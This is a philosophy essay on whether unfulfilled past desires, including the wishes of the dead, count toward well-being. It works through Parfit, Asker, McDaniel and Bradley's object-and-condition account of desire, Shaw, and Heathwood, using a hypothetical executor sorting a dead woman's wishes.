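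Desire theorists disagree about whether fulfilling a past desire contributes to a person's well-being. *Past Desires and Well-being*, a 2013 conference talk on Oxford Podcasts, argues that desire theorists should not count the fulfilment of past desires about the present, even when those desires were not conditional on their own persistence. Donald Bruckner, in a 2013 paper whose abstract is on PhilArchive, rejects the theory that only present desires for present states of affairs count. On that theory, if a man wants fame today and becomes famous tomorrow, the fame is good for him only if he still wants it tomorrow. The theory would also treat the wish for the stranger's success in the same way as the wish for a swim, even if the person had firmly distinguished the two.

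### Changing one's mind, losing interest and dying

Parfit considers a better reply that the Self-interest Theorist could give. People can rationally ignore a desire they lost *because they changed their mind* about what was worth wanting, since they now reject the value judgement it rested on. But death ends a desire without the person having rejected anything. So the theorist can let the living disregard desires they have abandoned and still insist that the desires people had when they died count.

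This idea is appealing and matches how people treat the wishes of the dead. If Mara had come to think that a dam would do more good than harm, nobody would have to defer to her old opinion. But she died opposed to it, so that was her final opinion.

Parfit finds the claim about rejected values plausible, except for people who regard their own change of mind as a corruption. He mentions poets whose selections get worse with each edition of their *Selected Poems*. A poet who suspected this of himself would do well to trust his earlier choice. But Parfit points out that this poet would still believe what he used to believe, even if he cared less about it.

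However, the reply fails as a defence of the Self-interest Theory, because many desires fade without any change of mind. A person can care strongly about only a few of the many things worth caring about, and her concern may shift from one to another without her deciding that the first mattered less. Parfit stops thinking about the stranger on the train without concluding that her success is unimportant.

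Parfit's other example is his own desire, between the ages of seven and twenty-four, to be a poet. He wanted this more than anything else. He knew that other careers might tempt him, and he wanted to be a poet even if he later stopped wanting it. He no longer wants to be one, though he thinks poetry just as worthwhile as before. The theorist therefore can't say that he has rejected the values behind his old desire, and must either claim that he has a strong reason to start writing poems or allow him to ignore a desire merely because it is past. Parfit expects most people to find the first option hard to believe.

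They probably do, but the example may be persuasive partly because it is about poetry. It is hard to write a good poem without wanting to, and a reluctant poet would not fulfil the boy's wish very well. Suppose instead that the boy had most wanted his village to keep its library, and that the man, who has not thought about it for decades, could save it by signing a form. Many people would feel that the boy's wish gave him at least some reason to sign. They might also be responding to the value of libraries, so the case is not decisive, but it makes it less obvious that a faded desire gives no reason to act.

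Parfit also thinks the reply harms the Self-interest Theory where it does apply. If values a person has rejected give her no reason to act, neither should values she rejects now but will adopt later. He quotes Thomas Nagel's example of someone who values sex, spontaneity and frequent risks, and who expects to value security, status and tranquillity in twenty years. The Self-interest Theory requires him to give those future values the same weight as his present ones, apart from a discount for uncertainty, even if he now thinks them contemptible. He would have to think twice before signing a petition that might embarrass him in middle age, which Parfit calls clearly irrational.

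This shows that the distinction between changing one's mind and dying can't rescue a theory about what the living have reason to do, but it doesn't refute the distinction itself. Asker has since used the distinction to examine whether events after a person's death can harm her by frustrating her desires. Asker counts a desire as abandoned if the person changed her mind, consciously or not, and as involuntarily lost if death or sudden cognitive impairment removed it. She argues that an event harms a person if it makes false something that person wants to be true, unless the person will have abandoned the desire before the time it concerns.

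Asker supports the distinction with the case of Andy, who is about to turn eighty and wants exactly one poem recited at his party. He first chooses Maya Angelou's *Still I Rise*, but after careful thought he switches to her *On Aging*. A few days before the party, a stroke leaves him unable to have desires about anything as complex as poetry. Both desires are now past, and neither was conditional on its own persistence, since each time he wanted the poem recited whether or not he would still want to hear it. Yet almost anyone would say his family should recite *On Aging*, because he had given up the first choice but not the second. Asker makes the same point about Alex, who changes his choice of poem for his funeral and then dies.

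According to Asker, the philosopher David Boonin, who also defends the possibility of harm after death, thinks it ad hoc to say that frustrating an involuntarily lost desire affects a person's well-being but frustrating an abandoned one does not. Boonin prefers to distinguish harm to a person's life as a whole from harm to the part that remains. That distinction helps with Chris, whose friends make the rest of his life go better by playing what he now likes, but not with Alex, who has no remaining life when his family choose a poem. Asker seems to be right, at least about which poem to read. An executor who finds two incompatible letters about a funeral follows the later one unless he has a special reason not to, such as evidence of confusion.

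Douglas Portmore raises two harder cases. If Alex had switched between the poems every week, it would be arbitrary to give full weight to whichever he favoured on the day he died. And if a person worked towards something for years, then dropped it only because of a sudden infatuation, it seems implausible that frustrating the old desire could do her no harm. Asker replies that her principle states only one sufficient condition for harm, so it doesn't imply that abandoned desires never count. She adds that one could restrict it to long-standing and stable desires, which would exclude both the infatuation and the weekly changes of poem.

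The restriction is sensible, but some desires are lost in neither of the two ways she describes. Parfit lost his wish to be a poet without having a stroke or judging poetry worthless. He says that he changed his mind only in the sense that he changed his intentions. If Mara had once longed to see the valley's old songs in print but had then drifted into other interests, her executor could not say that she had rejected the project, or that it was still one of her wishes at death. Her desire may have been unconditional when she had it, but people rarely expect others to act on everything they once cared about. Without some sign that she still stood by it, he would be right to rank it well below the wishes she died with.

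### Vorobej, Luper and the step from the living to the dead

If a person has no reason to fulfil desires she no longer cares about, it can seem that nothing done after her death matters to her desires, since the dead no longer care about anything. *Past desires and the dead* (Luper 2005) examines an argument of this sort. Luper suspects that many readers of *Reasons and Persons*, including Mark Vorobej in "Past Desires" (1998), think Parfit is committed to something like it. If they were right, Parfit would have to give up what Luper calls the post-mortem thesis, which is, according to an abstract on PhilArchive, the claim that posthumous events may harm people who die.

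Luper thinks the argument is subtly equivocal and that Parfit can resist it. The phrase "no longer care about" could easily carry two meanings. The old man who has lost interest in Venice no longer cares about it because his concern has moved elsewhere, while a woman who died last week fighting for Venice no longer cares about it only in the sense that she no longer exists. A premise about the first sense doesn't support a conclusion about the second. Asker counts Luper among those who have endorsed adding the proviso about abandoned desires, and the proviso depends on keeping these senses apart.

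The argument also moves from what a living person has reason to do to what is bad for a dead person. Parfit leaves the second question open. He says it seems defensible either to claim or to deny that the ruin of Venice would make the life of the dead person who saved it go worse.

Luper ends by doubting the premise that people have no reason to fulfil desires they no longer care about. Parfit's stated conclusion in the pages on Venice and the poet is more cautious than that premise. He argues that the Self-interest Theorist must either accept an incredible claim about past desires or give up neutrality about time, and he leaves the theorist to choose. But he clearly expects readers to find it incredible that an adult should write poems to please the boy he was. A critic who doesn't find this incredible could accept the claim about past desires and keep the theory.

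### Hare's now-for-then preferences

The utilitarian philosopher R. M. Hare described such cases differently, labelling preferences by when a person has them and what time they are about. Wanting a drink of water now is a now-for-now preference. Wanting now to have water on tomorrow's walk is a now-for-then preference, and wanting water when thirsty on the walk will be a then-for-then preference. Rønnow-Rasmussen renames some of these and adds "past-for-now" for a past preference about the present, such as the sister's old objection to selling the house this year.

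In *Moral Thinking* (1981), Hare requires people always to have an overriding preference now for maximising the satisfaction of their now-for-now and then-for-then preferences. A now-for-then preference, such as what someone wants today for next year, therefore has to give way to what she will want next year. Hajdin (1990), who quotes the passage in *External and Now-For-Then Preferences in Hare's Theory*, remarks that the requirement can easily look ad hoc. An executor who followed it would also have nothing to do for Mara, because her wish about the grave was a now-for-then preference for as long as she had it, and by the time of the burial she had no then-for-then preferences to satisfy.

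Hare's labels record two times but leave out the condition that interested Parfit. On the morning of her death, Mara's wish to swim that night and her wish about the grave were both now-for-then preferences. Only the first depended on what she would want when the time came, so it could be redescribed as a preference that her then-for-then preference be satisfied. Hajdin discusses an account on which genuine now-for-then preferences are ill-formed. He notes that this account would look more plausible if such preferences were also extremely rare and most apparent cases were misleading expressions of some other preference. Mara's wish to swim fits that description well, but her wish about the grave does not, because she did not expect to want anything by the time her friends came to dig it.

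## Separating what is wanted from the condition on wanting it

Suppose Mara wanted to swim later if she still felt like it, but died first. It would be odd to say that she got what she wanted, but almost as odd to say she missed out. The usual philosophical account of desire allows only those two verdicts, so it cannot describe the desire as cancelled. Her executor can allow for this third verdict by recording, for each want, both what she wanted and the condition under which the want applied.

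### Tom loses his appetite

Philosophers usually describe a desire as a relation between a person and a single proposition, a claim that is either true or false. Shaw (2020), in *Desire and Satisfaction*, calls this the standard view. On this view, a desire is satisfied if the proposition is true and frustrated if it is false. Mara's wish about the dam fits this view. It relates her to the proposition that nobody dams the river, so whether it is satisfied depends only on what happens to the river.

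Shaw discusses a difficulty that Shieva Kleinschmidt, Kris McDaniel and Ben Bradley have raised. A man called Tom wants to eat, which on the standard view seems to relate him to the proposition that he eats. Before he has eaten anything, he loses the desire. The evening could then end in either of two ways:

1. Tom eats anyway, so as not to offend his host. The proposition is true, so his desire to eat is satisfied.
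2. Tom goes to bed without eating. The proposition is false, so his desire to eat is frustrated.

McDaniel and Bradley think it is plainly wrong to call Tom's earlier desire either satisfied or frustrated. When he eats to be polite, the meal doesn't satisfy the appetite he had an hour before. When he goes to bed without eating, he isn't missing anything he cares about. But if every proposition is true or false, the standard view implies that his desire was either satisfied or frustrated.

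The same problem arises for desires that rest on a mistake. *Desires with Presuppositions* (2008), a blog post about McDaniel and Bradley's work, gives the example of a child who wants Santa to have a nice Christmas. Santa does not exist, so he has neither a nice Christmas nor a miserable one, and it would be strange to tell the child's parents that their daughter's desire had been thwarted.

### Putting the condition inside the proposition

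An obvious repair is to keep the standard view and change the proposition. Perhaps Tom wanted it to be true that *if he still wants to eat, he eats*, rather than simply that he eats. Shaw names Stephen Schiffer and Ingmar Persson among the philosophers who have argued for some kind of conditional content.

In elementary logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, whatever happens with B. So Tom's desire is satisfied as soon as he loses his appetite, and a pill that killed his hunger would satisfy it as well as supper would. The result is even stranger for Mara, who wanted pain relief if she lived into her eighties but died in her fifties. Her death made the conditional true and so satisfied her desire. On a theory that measures a life by its satisfied desires, each plan she had made for old age would give her something to gain by dying early.

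"If" may not work this way in ordinary speech. The linguist Kai von Fintel starts from a different account in his slides (von Fintel, *Conditional desires*). On that account, "if A, then B" is true when B holds in the situations most like the actual one in which A holds. The repair still fails. Whether Tom's lost desire is satisfied would depend on whether he would have eaten if he had stayed hungry. If his host had burnt the supper, Tom would have a frustrated desire to eat while he lay content in bed. To find out whether Mara's desire for pain relief was satisfied, her executor would have to work out how well doctors would have treated her thirty years from now.

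People sometimes want a conditional to be true. Von Fintel's example is wanting a light to go on if somebody opens the door. An electrician can satisfy that desire with good wiring even if the door stays shut. Von Fintel contrasts this with a football fan who wants Borussia Dortmund to win the Champions League and, if they don't, wants Barcelona to win. The fan is setting aside the outcomes in which Dortmund win and saying which of the others he likes best. He isn't hoping for a connection between Dortmund's failure and Barcelona's success. Von Fintel calls this a restricted desire and points out that it need not be a second choice. For example, Dawn, who has bet on 8 and 11 at roulette, wants 11 if the number is odd and 8 if it is even.

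A sentence with "if" and "want" can also be about what somebody *would* want. "If April lives in Bolivia, she wants to live in Bolivia" is a guess about April's preferences in that case. "If I become a zombie, I want you to shoot me", which von Fintel takes from Robert Pasternak, expresses what the speaker wants now, even though they might well object once they were a zombie. The difference matters when reading a dead person's letters. If Mara wrote that she wanted music in her room if she ever lost consciousness, she was expressing a wish she had at the time, not predicting what she would want while unconscious.

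Another repair is to treat the condition as part of what the person wants, so that Tom wants *to go on wanting to eat, and to eat*. This is no better, because it turns a lost appetite into a frustrated desire. But some desires do have this form. In *Desires with Presuppositions*, a student suggests the case of someone who wants tea on condition that there is sugar, and the reply is that this person more plausibly just wants tea and sugar. If there is no sugar, she has failed to get what she wanted. The post's test is whether lacking the thing is in some sense bad from the person's own point of view. It is for the tea drinker, but not for Tom, who is no longer hungry.

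### An object and a condition

In their 2008 paper "Desires", McDaniel and Bradley argue that a desire relates a person to two propositions, an object and a condition. The object is what she wants, and the condition is what must be true for the desire to apply. If the condition holds, the desire is satisfied or frustrated depending on whether the object is true. If the condition fails, the desire is cancelled. They compare this to a conditional bet. Suppose two friends bet on a match on condition that the home team's best striker plays. If an injury in the warm-up keeps the striker out, the bet is off and neither friend wins or loses.

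This account covers all desires, because it gives even an unconditional desire a trivial condition, one that holds whatever happens. The table shows how the account differs from the repairs.

| What happens to Tom | "I eat" | "If I still want to, I eat" | "I still want to, and I eat" | Object: I eat. Condition: I still want to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He stays hungry and eats | Satisfied | Satisfied | Satisfied | Satisfied |
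| He stays hungry and does not eat | Frustrated | Frustrated | Frustrated | Frustrated |
| He loses the desire and eats anyway | Satisfied | Satisfied | Frustrated | Cancelled |
| He loses the desire and goes to bed | Frustrated | Satisfied | Frustrated | Cancelled |

Von Fintel considers a way to get the last column from one proposition. It uses Nuel Belnap's idea that "if A, then B" is true when both are true, false when A is true and B is false, and neither when A is false. Tom's desire could then relate him to a single conditional that is neither true nor false. This seems to move cancellation from the desire to the proposition, and for practical purposes it makes no difference which of them we say it belongs to.

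A desire can be cancelled while the person still has it. *Desires based on false beliefs* (2010) gives the example of a vengeful man who wants somebody to suffer for having injured him. If asked whether he wants this even if the other man didn't do it, he would presumably say no. So if the injury never happened, his desire is cancelled, even though he feels it as strongly as ever. Similarly, someone might leave a letter asking their executor to keep a nephew away from the funeral because of a theft. If the nephew stole nothing, the wish may never have applied.

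A desire can seem conditional when it is only outweighed by a stronger one. McDaniel and Bradley suggested that even an ordinary desire, such as wanting Bob to be happy, is conditional on his happiness not having terrible consequences, such as a billion deaths. *Desires with Presuppositions* objects that a person who learned of the deaths would still want Bob to be happy but would want to prevent the deaths far more. She would still be sorry about Bob, whereas nobody is sorry about an ice cream they no longer feel like eating. Bradley agreed in a comment that outweighing seems the better description here. So if the executor decides that Mara's daughter needs the money more than the river does, Mara's wish about the river still applies, and something is lost by not fulfilling it.

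Liz Harman is more sceptical about conditional desires. She suggests that many are really unconditional desires that the person hasn't thought through. A child who wants to be a fireman when he grows up takes it for granted that he will still want to be one. According to *Theorizing about desire* (2008), treating his desire as conditional has the advantage of explaining why the grown man is no worse off if he has lost interest and does something else.

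Harman is surely right about what goes through a child's mind, and most adults don't think about conditions either. Mara probably didn't consider that she might die before her swim. If desires had only the conditions people consciously attached to them, hardly any would be conditional. The condition seems to depend instead on how she would have answered if someone had asked, although she may have had no answer to some questions.

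Another worry is that some of these wants are hardly desires. A person can prefer eating chocolate to not eating it, supposing that she craves it, without wanting any now. When *Desires with Presuppositions* asks what more a conditional desire involves, Bradley replies that it is "something warmer", like an urge. At fifty, Mara may have had no urge about either pain relief in her eighties or her grave. But people leave instructions about things they have calmly decided as well as things they long for, so an executor should count settled preferences of both kinds.

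### A condition that mentions the desire itself

On McDaniel and Bradley's account, Tom's condition is difficult to state in full. Tom wants to eat, on condition that he still wants to eat. But the desire in the condition is the same conditional desire, so he wants to eat, on condition that he still wants to eat on condition that he still wants to eat, and so on without end.

Treating the desire in the condition as unconditional doesn't help, because Tom has no unconditional desire to eat. He would never meet the condition, so his desire would be cancelled even while he sat hungry at the table.

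Shaw notes that McDaniel and Bradley deal with this by making their analysis more complex, and thinks the complexity makes a simpler solution more attractive. A desire might instead refer to itself, so that Tom wants to eat as long as he still has *this* desire. Shaw mentions this kind of content when discussing another puzzle, about the time at which Tom wants to eat. Self-reference would stop the regress, but it would leave unexplained how a desire can be part of its own content. An executor can use the account without solving this problem, because he understands what it would have been for Mara to feel like a swim at nine o'clock.

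### Shaw's defence of one proposition

Shaw thinks Tom's case gives no reason to abandon the standard view, because "satisfied" is ambiguous. The phrase "Tom's desire" can refer to what Tom desires, as when someone calls his desire unattainable, or to his state of mind, as when someone calls it intense. Shaw distinguishes three things that people can mean by calling a desire satisfied:

- what the person desires is true;
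- the person's state of mind has a true content, as a true belief does;
- the person's state of mind has ended in the normal way.

Hunger normally ends when a person eats and becomes full, but it can end in other ways. Wittgenstein joked, against Bertrand Russell, that if a punch in the stomach took away his appetite for an apple, Russell's theory would imply that he had wanted the punch. Conversely, a person with an insatiable desire to eat may be eating, which makes the content of her desire true, without the desire ever ending.

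Shaw applies this to the version in which Tom eats out of politeness. If "satisfied" means that what Tom desired is true, his desire is satisfied, because he did eat, and there is nothing wrong with saying so. If it means that his desire ended normally, it isn't satisfied, because it had already ended before the meal, so the meal could not end it. The standard view seems to contradict our intuitions only if we switch meanings partway through the argument.

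This explains the polite meal well but Tom's going to bed less convincingly. He did not eat, and his desire did not end through eating, so it counts as frustrated on both meanings. Shaw therefore has to reject McDaniel and Bradley's judgement about this version. Shaw considers whether they might mean something narrower by "frustrated", such as that Tom *feels* frustrated, and replies that the standard view could then use the word "unsatisfied" instead. But that would still class Tom's desire with that of a man who goes to bed starving, and the two cases seem to differ in more than how the men feel.

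Farokhi Kakesh (2023), in *Desire satisfaction and its discontents*, accepts this consequence. When Parfit's swimmer loses interest and stays on the shore, his past desire is frustrated, although he is not. According to Farokhi Kakesh, only felt satisfaction requires the desire to last until it is fulfilled.

That is a natural thing to say about a living swimmer, but it doesn't help sort the wishes of the dead. If Mara's friends buried her in the wrong cemetery, her wish about the grave would be frustrated in the same sense as her wish to swim. Yet her executor has to treat the two wishes differently, so he needs another distinction between them.

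### What the dispute changes for an executor

Shaw draws the further distinction in terms of reasons, counting a desire as conditional on its own persistence if it stops giving anybody a reason to act once it is past. The distinction can't be that people want some things only as long as they want them, because that is trivially true of everything anyone wants. A lapsed wish to go swimming gives nobody a reason to arrange a swim. But if Alice wanted David Bowie's "Heroes" at her funeral, then, other things being equal, her executor has some reason to have it played, even though Alice no longer has any mental states. Shaw doesn't try to explain why some desires keep giving reasons and others don't.

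On either account, Mara's executor can ignore the swim but should take the grave seriously. The dispute matters more to a desire-fulfilment theorist assessing how well her life went. *Desires with Presuppositions* suggests that satisfied desires should count in a person's favour, thwarted ones against, and cancelled ones not at all. Without the category of cancelled desires, the theorist needs a separate rule to avoid counting every abandoned plan for a snack or an outing as a loss.

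The executor also has a practical reason to prefer McDaniel and Bradley's terms. If a conditional desire is defined as one that gives no reason once it is past, he has to know whether the swim gives him a reason before he can classify it, and he was classifying it partly to find that out. On McDaniel and Bradley's terms, he can start with the condition Mara attached, which is a fact about what she wanted. Separating conditions from reasons also lets him describe wishes that outlast a person without giving anybody a reason. Suppose a man dies hoping that a rival's bridge will collapse. His hope wasn't conditional on his being alive to enjoy it, so it can still come true, but it gives no engineer a reason to loosen the bolts. Shaw could reply that it gives a very weak reason, which other reasons outweigh, though most people would probably say it gives none.

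None of this shows that Shaw is wrong about the logic of desire. Shaw does not claim that the standard view is better overall, and allows that McDaniel and Bradley's account may be worth having because it solves other puzzles. An executor can write down what a person wanted, and the conditions on wanting it, without deciding whether every desire has two contents.

### Williams's distinction in these terms

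Williams's desires that are conditional on being alive can easily be stated this way, as desires whose condition requires the person to be alive. Categorical desires are harder to state this way. Bradley and McDaniel discuss them in "Death and Desires" (2013). According to Soifer's (2017) review of *The Metaphysics and Ethics of Death*, which includes the chapter, they distinguish desires from preferences and thwarting a desire from cancelling it. They argue that Williams left "categorical desires" open to many interpretations, none of which is as useful as he seemed to think for "understanding the evil of death or the wrongness of killing".

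The distinction between object and condition shows a further difficulty for the categorical desire views that Timmerman rejects. If a desire is categorical whenever it doesn't assume that the person will be alive, death leaves many categorical desires unthwarted, including Mara's wish about the dam. Anyone who explains the evil of death by thwarted desires must therefore identify which categorical desires death itself frustrates. Mara's executor has to divide the category too, though he is more interested in the ones it doesn't frustrate.

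### What death does to a desire

Suppose that a desire has not yet come true when the person dies, and that her death is not itself what she wanted. Whether the desire still holds depends on whether its condition or its object requires her to be alive at the time in question:

- **Cancelled:** if the condition requires her to be alive, the condition fails when she dies, so the desire no longer applies.
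- **Frustrated:** if only the object requires her to be alive, the desire still applies but can no longer be satisfied.
- **Open:** if neither requires her to be alive, death doesn't settle the matter, and later events can still satisfy or frustrate the desire.
- **Beginning to apply:** if the condition is that she is dead, the desire had no application until she died, and what people do afterwards will satisfy or frustrate it.

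The executor should look at the condition on Mara's desire before its object. Mara had to be alive in her eighties to get pain relief then, so if he looked only at the object, he would conclude that her death had frustrated the desire. But she wanted the relief only on the condition that she was alive then, so the desire is cancelled. The order affects how we describe what she lost but not what he does next, since he can't give her pain relief in either case.

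"Requires" has to be taken strictly. Suppose Mara had hidden her mother's letters somewhere in the house, wanted her daughter to have them, and told nobody where they were. Mara's death makes it much less likely that her daughter will get them, but not impossible. The desire is therefore open, and there is reason to search the house for the letters.

When a desire depends on a condition that has nothing to do with death, whether it is frustrated or cancelled can remain unsettled for years after the person dies. A violinist may want to play at her orchestra's centenary concert if there is one. If she dies before then, her desire can never be satisfied. It is frustrated if the concert goes ahead without her, but cancelled if the orchestra goes bankrupt before the centenary.

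A burial wish needs a condition because the person doesn't want to be dead. If Mara had unconditionally wanted to lie in the grave beside her husband, she would have lacked something she wanted for as long as she lived, and dying would have brought her closer to getting it. A suicidal person's desire to be dead is unconditional in this way, and death satisfies it at once. Mara wanted to be beside her husband only given that she had to be buried somewhere, so nobody was failing her by leaving the plot empty while she was alive.

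### How the two tests are related

If death ends all desire, any desire that is conditional on its own persistence is also conditional on being alive. The argument is short:

1. A desire about a certain time is conditional on its own persistence only if its condition requires the person still to have it at that time.
2. A person who has a desire at that time is alive then, because the dead have no desires.
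3. So the condition also requires her to be alive at that time.

The reverse does not follow. The gambler's son, for example, wants his children to keep him out of casinos. Mara's desire for pain relief is similar, since she wouldn't have wanted doctors to withhold it just because dementia had left her unable to form any wish about medicine.

Williams's test, read as a test of what a desire assumes, picks out every desire that death cancels because the person no longer has it. So once an executor is certain that someone has died, he can set Parfit's test aside and ask only whether the condition on her desire required her to be alive. Parfit's test is needed for the living, who can stop wanting things in many ways other than dying.

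The argument depends on what it means to still have a desire. People don't stop wanting their children to do well when they fall asleep, so having a desire can't mean consciously feeling it. Still having a desire is also different from not having changed one's mind. If Mara wanted to be buried beside her husband on condition that she had not changed her mind, and she died without changing it, the condition stays met because she can no longer change it. Someone who believes that the dead go on wanting things, like the man who expects to watch his roses from heaven, will reject the second step.

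### Mara's list

The table sorts all eight of Mara's wants. Two appear on more than one line because her wording could express more than one desire.

| What Mara wanted | Object | Condition | Effect of her death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain relief in her eighties | She gets relief from pain | She is alive in her eighties | Cancelled |
| To see her daughter graduate | She sees her daughter graduate | None | Frustrated |
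| That her daughter do well | Her daughter does well | None | Open |
| The book, as something to write | She finishes the book | None | Frustrated |
| The book, as something for people to read | Somebody finishes the book | None, or that she cannot finish it | Open, or beginning to apply |
| That nobody dam the river | Nobody dams the river | None | Open |
| A swim that night | She swims | She still feels like it | Cancelled |
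| Burial beside her husband | Her body lies beside his | She is dead and has not changed her mind | Beginning to apply |
| The monthly gift, as something she enjoyed giving | She gives to the fund each month | She still enjoys giving | Cancelled |
| The monthly gift, as help for the river | The fund has the money | None | Open |

"None" means she attached no condition that matters here, though she would no doubt have dropped her wish about the dam if the river had dried up.

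It is unclear whether Mara's desire to see her daughter graduate was conditional. If she wanted to see the ceremony only if there was one, then her death has frustrated the desire only if her daughter eventually graduates. If her daughter leaves university next year, the desire is cancelled. Most parents are more like the tea drinker who wants both tea and sugar. They want their child to graduate and they want to be there, so they would be disappointed if either didn't happen. On that reading, Mara's death has already frustrated her desire to see the graduation, and her hope that her daughter would graduate at all is better seen as part of wanting her to do well.

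Mara's desire to make the monthly gift may depend on a condition that doesn't mention her being alive. She may have thought of the payments as a share of her salary, to continue for as long as she earned one. In that case she would have stopped paying if she had lost her job, however much she cared about the river. Her death also ends her salary, so it cancels the desire even though she never thought of it as depending on her being alive. We can't tell from the bank's standing instruction which desire she had, because the bank would keep making the same payments either way.

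### One sentence, two desires

The book is the hardest entry. Mara told people she wanted to finish it, and the colleague who has offered to complete it from her notes may feel that he is doing what she asked. Farokhi Kakesh discusses a similar misunderstanding. Jamie tells his mother he wants a Persian rug, and for his birthday she gives him one that hangs on a wall. He wanted one for his living-room floor, so what he told her was true but incomplete.

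Farokhi Kakesh reports a reply by David Braun, who argues that Jamie has two desires. Jamie wants a Persian rug for his living room, and because he realises that this requires having a Persian rug, he makes that a goal too. On Braun's view, the wall-hanging satisfies this second desire but not the more specific one. Farokhi Kakesh rejects this and insists that the wall-hanging does not satisfy Jamie's desire to have a Persian rug.

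If Braun's reasoning were sound, the colleague could argue that Mara must have wanted somebody to finish the book, because she could not finish it unless somebody did, and that he can still satisfy that desire. But if she wanted a finished book only as part of finishing it herself, her reason for wanting it disappeared when she could no longer do so. To show that she had a separate desire for the book to exist, the colleague needs some reason to think she would have wanted this even if she had known that she would never complete it. She might have believed, for instance, that the people of the valley ought to have a record of the river before anyone decided whether to dam it.

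Alternatively, Mara may have wanted to finish the book herself and wanted nobody else to touch it. Some writers ask friends to burn their drafts. Her wish to finish the book would then be frustrated, but her wish that nobody else finish it could still be respected. The colleague would frustrate that second wish if he finished the book, as he has offered to do. An executor who thinks only about the first wish may not notice that he could still help to frustrate the second.

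Perhaps most likely, Mara had a second choice, like the fan who wants Barcelona to win if Dortmund don't. She may have wanted to finish the book herself and, if she couldn't, wanted someone competent to finish it for her. The second desire is conditional on her being unable to finish it, and a stroke could have met that condition as well as her death did. An unconditional wish for somebody to finish the book is different, because it would have been satisfied if the colleague had completed the book behind her back the previous spring. She would have been furious at that, yet she might still have wanted him to take over once she could no longer do it herself.

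## Deciding whether a desire that outlasts its owner has a claim on anyone

Mara's executor can set aside her wishes for the swim and the pain relief. Her wishes about the dam, the grave and her daughter's future remain, and perhaps those about the book and the gift to the river fund do too. He still needs a reason to act on them, and different reasons apply to different wishes.

One possible reason to fulfill Mara's wishes is that her life goes better if they come true. Other reasons, such as a promise he made to her, might hold even if nothing can now be good or bad for her.

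### Which open desires bear on her own good

On the unrestricted desire-fulfilment theory, every open desire counts. Parfit thinks this includes too much. He imagines meeting a stranger who has what people believe is a fatal disease, and strongly wanting the stranger to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger recovers without Parfit hearing of it. The unrestricted theory implies that the recovery made Parfit's life go better, which he finds implausible.

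The Success Theory avoids this result because Parfit's wish for the stranger's recovery was not about his own life. It counts the wish of someone who spent fifty years trying to save Venice, but not the wish of someone who only hoped the city would survive. Mara falls in between, because she paid into the river fund every month but her friends would hardly call the river her life's work. Parfit doesn't say how much effort is enough, so two people who accept the theory could disagree about whether a dam would make her life go worse.

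An exile might say that he wants to live the life of someone whose children do well, which seems to turn a desire about his children into one about himself. Parfit rejects this way of stretching the theory because he denies that the desire is really about the exile's own life. He offers a comparison: when he cuts his cheek while shaving, it becomes true of Confucius that he lived on a planet where somebody later cut one more cheek, but nothing has really happened to Confucius. By the same reasoning, Mara's wish that her daughter do well is not about Mara's own life, though a wish to have brought her daughter up well would be.

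Heathwood mentions the alternative of counting aims instead of desires. The stranger's recovery was never one of Parfit's aims, but Zed made his cremation an aim simply by telling people he wanted it. An executor may find this easier to apply, since he can look for something Mara did, such as arranging the monthly payments. But it could exclude a wish that someone cared about deeply but never mentioned or acted on.

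Mark Overvold, who also accepts a desire theory, excludes everything that happens after death. According to Heathwood, he counts a desire only if the desired event requires the person to exist when it occurs. Mara's swim meets this requirement, but her burial doesn't. This restriction therefore excludes every wish her executor could still act on. It also seems to exclude some desires of the living. Even if Mara had lived to see a dam built, the frustration of her wish about the river would not, on his view, have been bad for her in itself.

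### Desires the person has left behind

Anyone who thinks that fulfilling dead people's wishes is good for them can use Parfit's test to decide which wishes matter, and count the unconditional ones even when nobody has them any longer.

Richard Brandt's example of his six-year-old son makes this harder to accept. The boy decides he wants to celebrate his fiftieth birthday by riding a roller coaster. Brandt thinks that someone planning for the boy's lifetime good can ignore this desire. That is easy to explain if the desire was conditional on its own persistence. But Heathwood supposes that the boy, asked whether he wanted the ride even if he no longer felt like it at fifty, would have emphatically said yes. It still seems implausible that missing the ride is even slightly bad for the man.

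The natural reply is that the son changed his mind, whereas Mara died without changing hers. Heathwood doubts that this is enough, because we could still ignore the son's desire if he had lost it by hitting his head. That is a problem for Asker's proviso, which discounts only the desires people abandon. But we may ignore it partly because of the life he has led since, including his later wants and his dislike of roller coasters. Mara has no later life that her wish about the grave could interfere with. The example is therefore better evidence about the living than about the dead, though it shows that a person's firm "yes" is not always decisive.

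### Who the victim would be

If frustrating Mara's wishes is bad for her after she has ceased to exist, we need to explain who suffers the harm. Feinberg originally answered that her interests themselves suffer it. *The interests of the dead* quotes his suggestion that some of a person's interests survive her, as the debts and claims of her estate do. In 1984 he withdrew the idea that interests are the true subjects of harm because, as Heathwood reports, it treated each interest as "a little person in its own right".

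He then adopted George Pitcher's answer. Pitcher distinguishes the ante-mortem person, who lived and wanted things, from the post-mortem person, who is now "mouldering, perhaps, in a grave", a phrase quoted in *How to conceive the dignity of the dead*. Later events can harm only the ante-mortem person. If Mara's friends bury her in the wrong cemetery, they harm the living woman who wanted a different grave, because they make it true that her wish was never going to be fulfilled. Like Heathwood's smoker, they do this without changing the past.

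Pitcher's answer identifies a victim, but the executor still can't tell from it which of Mara's wishes to carry out. Brandt's son existed at six, when he wanted his roller-coaster ride, just as Mara existed on her last morning. If people are harmed at the time they have the desire, an abandoned desire has a victim too. So someone who accepts Pitcher's answer still needs to ask what condition Mara attached to each wish and whether she later gave up the wish.

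### The denial that the dead can benefit

Ernest Partridge rejects posthumous interests. He argues that an interest needs somebody to have it, and that after a death nobody is left to have one. *The interests of the dead* quotes the judgement he thinks defenders of duties to the dead must accept: "We owe X to P, and there is no P". Pitcher would reply that P is the woman who was once alive.

James Stacey Taylor, another sceptic, grants that later events can settle whether an earlier claim was true, but asks why we should also accept that they can settle whether somebody *was harmed*. Heathwood answers that no extra step is needed if having a frustrated desire is enough for harm. On his view, the burial shows that Mara's desire was frustrated, and the harm follows. This answer works for anyone who accepts his premise, but Taylor defends hedonism, on which an unfelt frustration is no harm.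 For a hedonist, it makes no difference to Mara's well-being whether her wish about the grave was conditional.

Some philosophers think fulfilling people's desires is good for them but have trouble applying this to the dead, because they can't find a time when the benefit would occur. Suppose Mara wanted to be buried beside her husband, and her friends bury her there on a Friday. Her desire is fulfilled only after she has stopped existing, when she no longer has it. The main answers to this problem give different times for the benefit.

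| View | When does the burial benefit Mara? |
|---|---|
| Time of desire | While she was alive and wanted it |
| Time of object | On Friday |
| Later time | On Friday, since the burial came after the desire |
| Fusion | Over a combined period made up of both times, but at neither alone |
| Concurrentism | Never, because the desire and the burial did not coincide |

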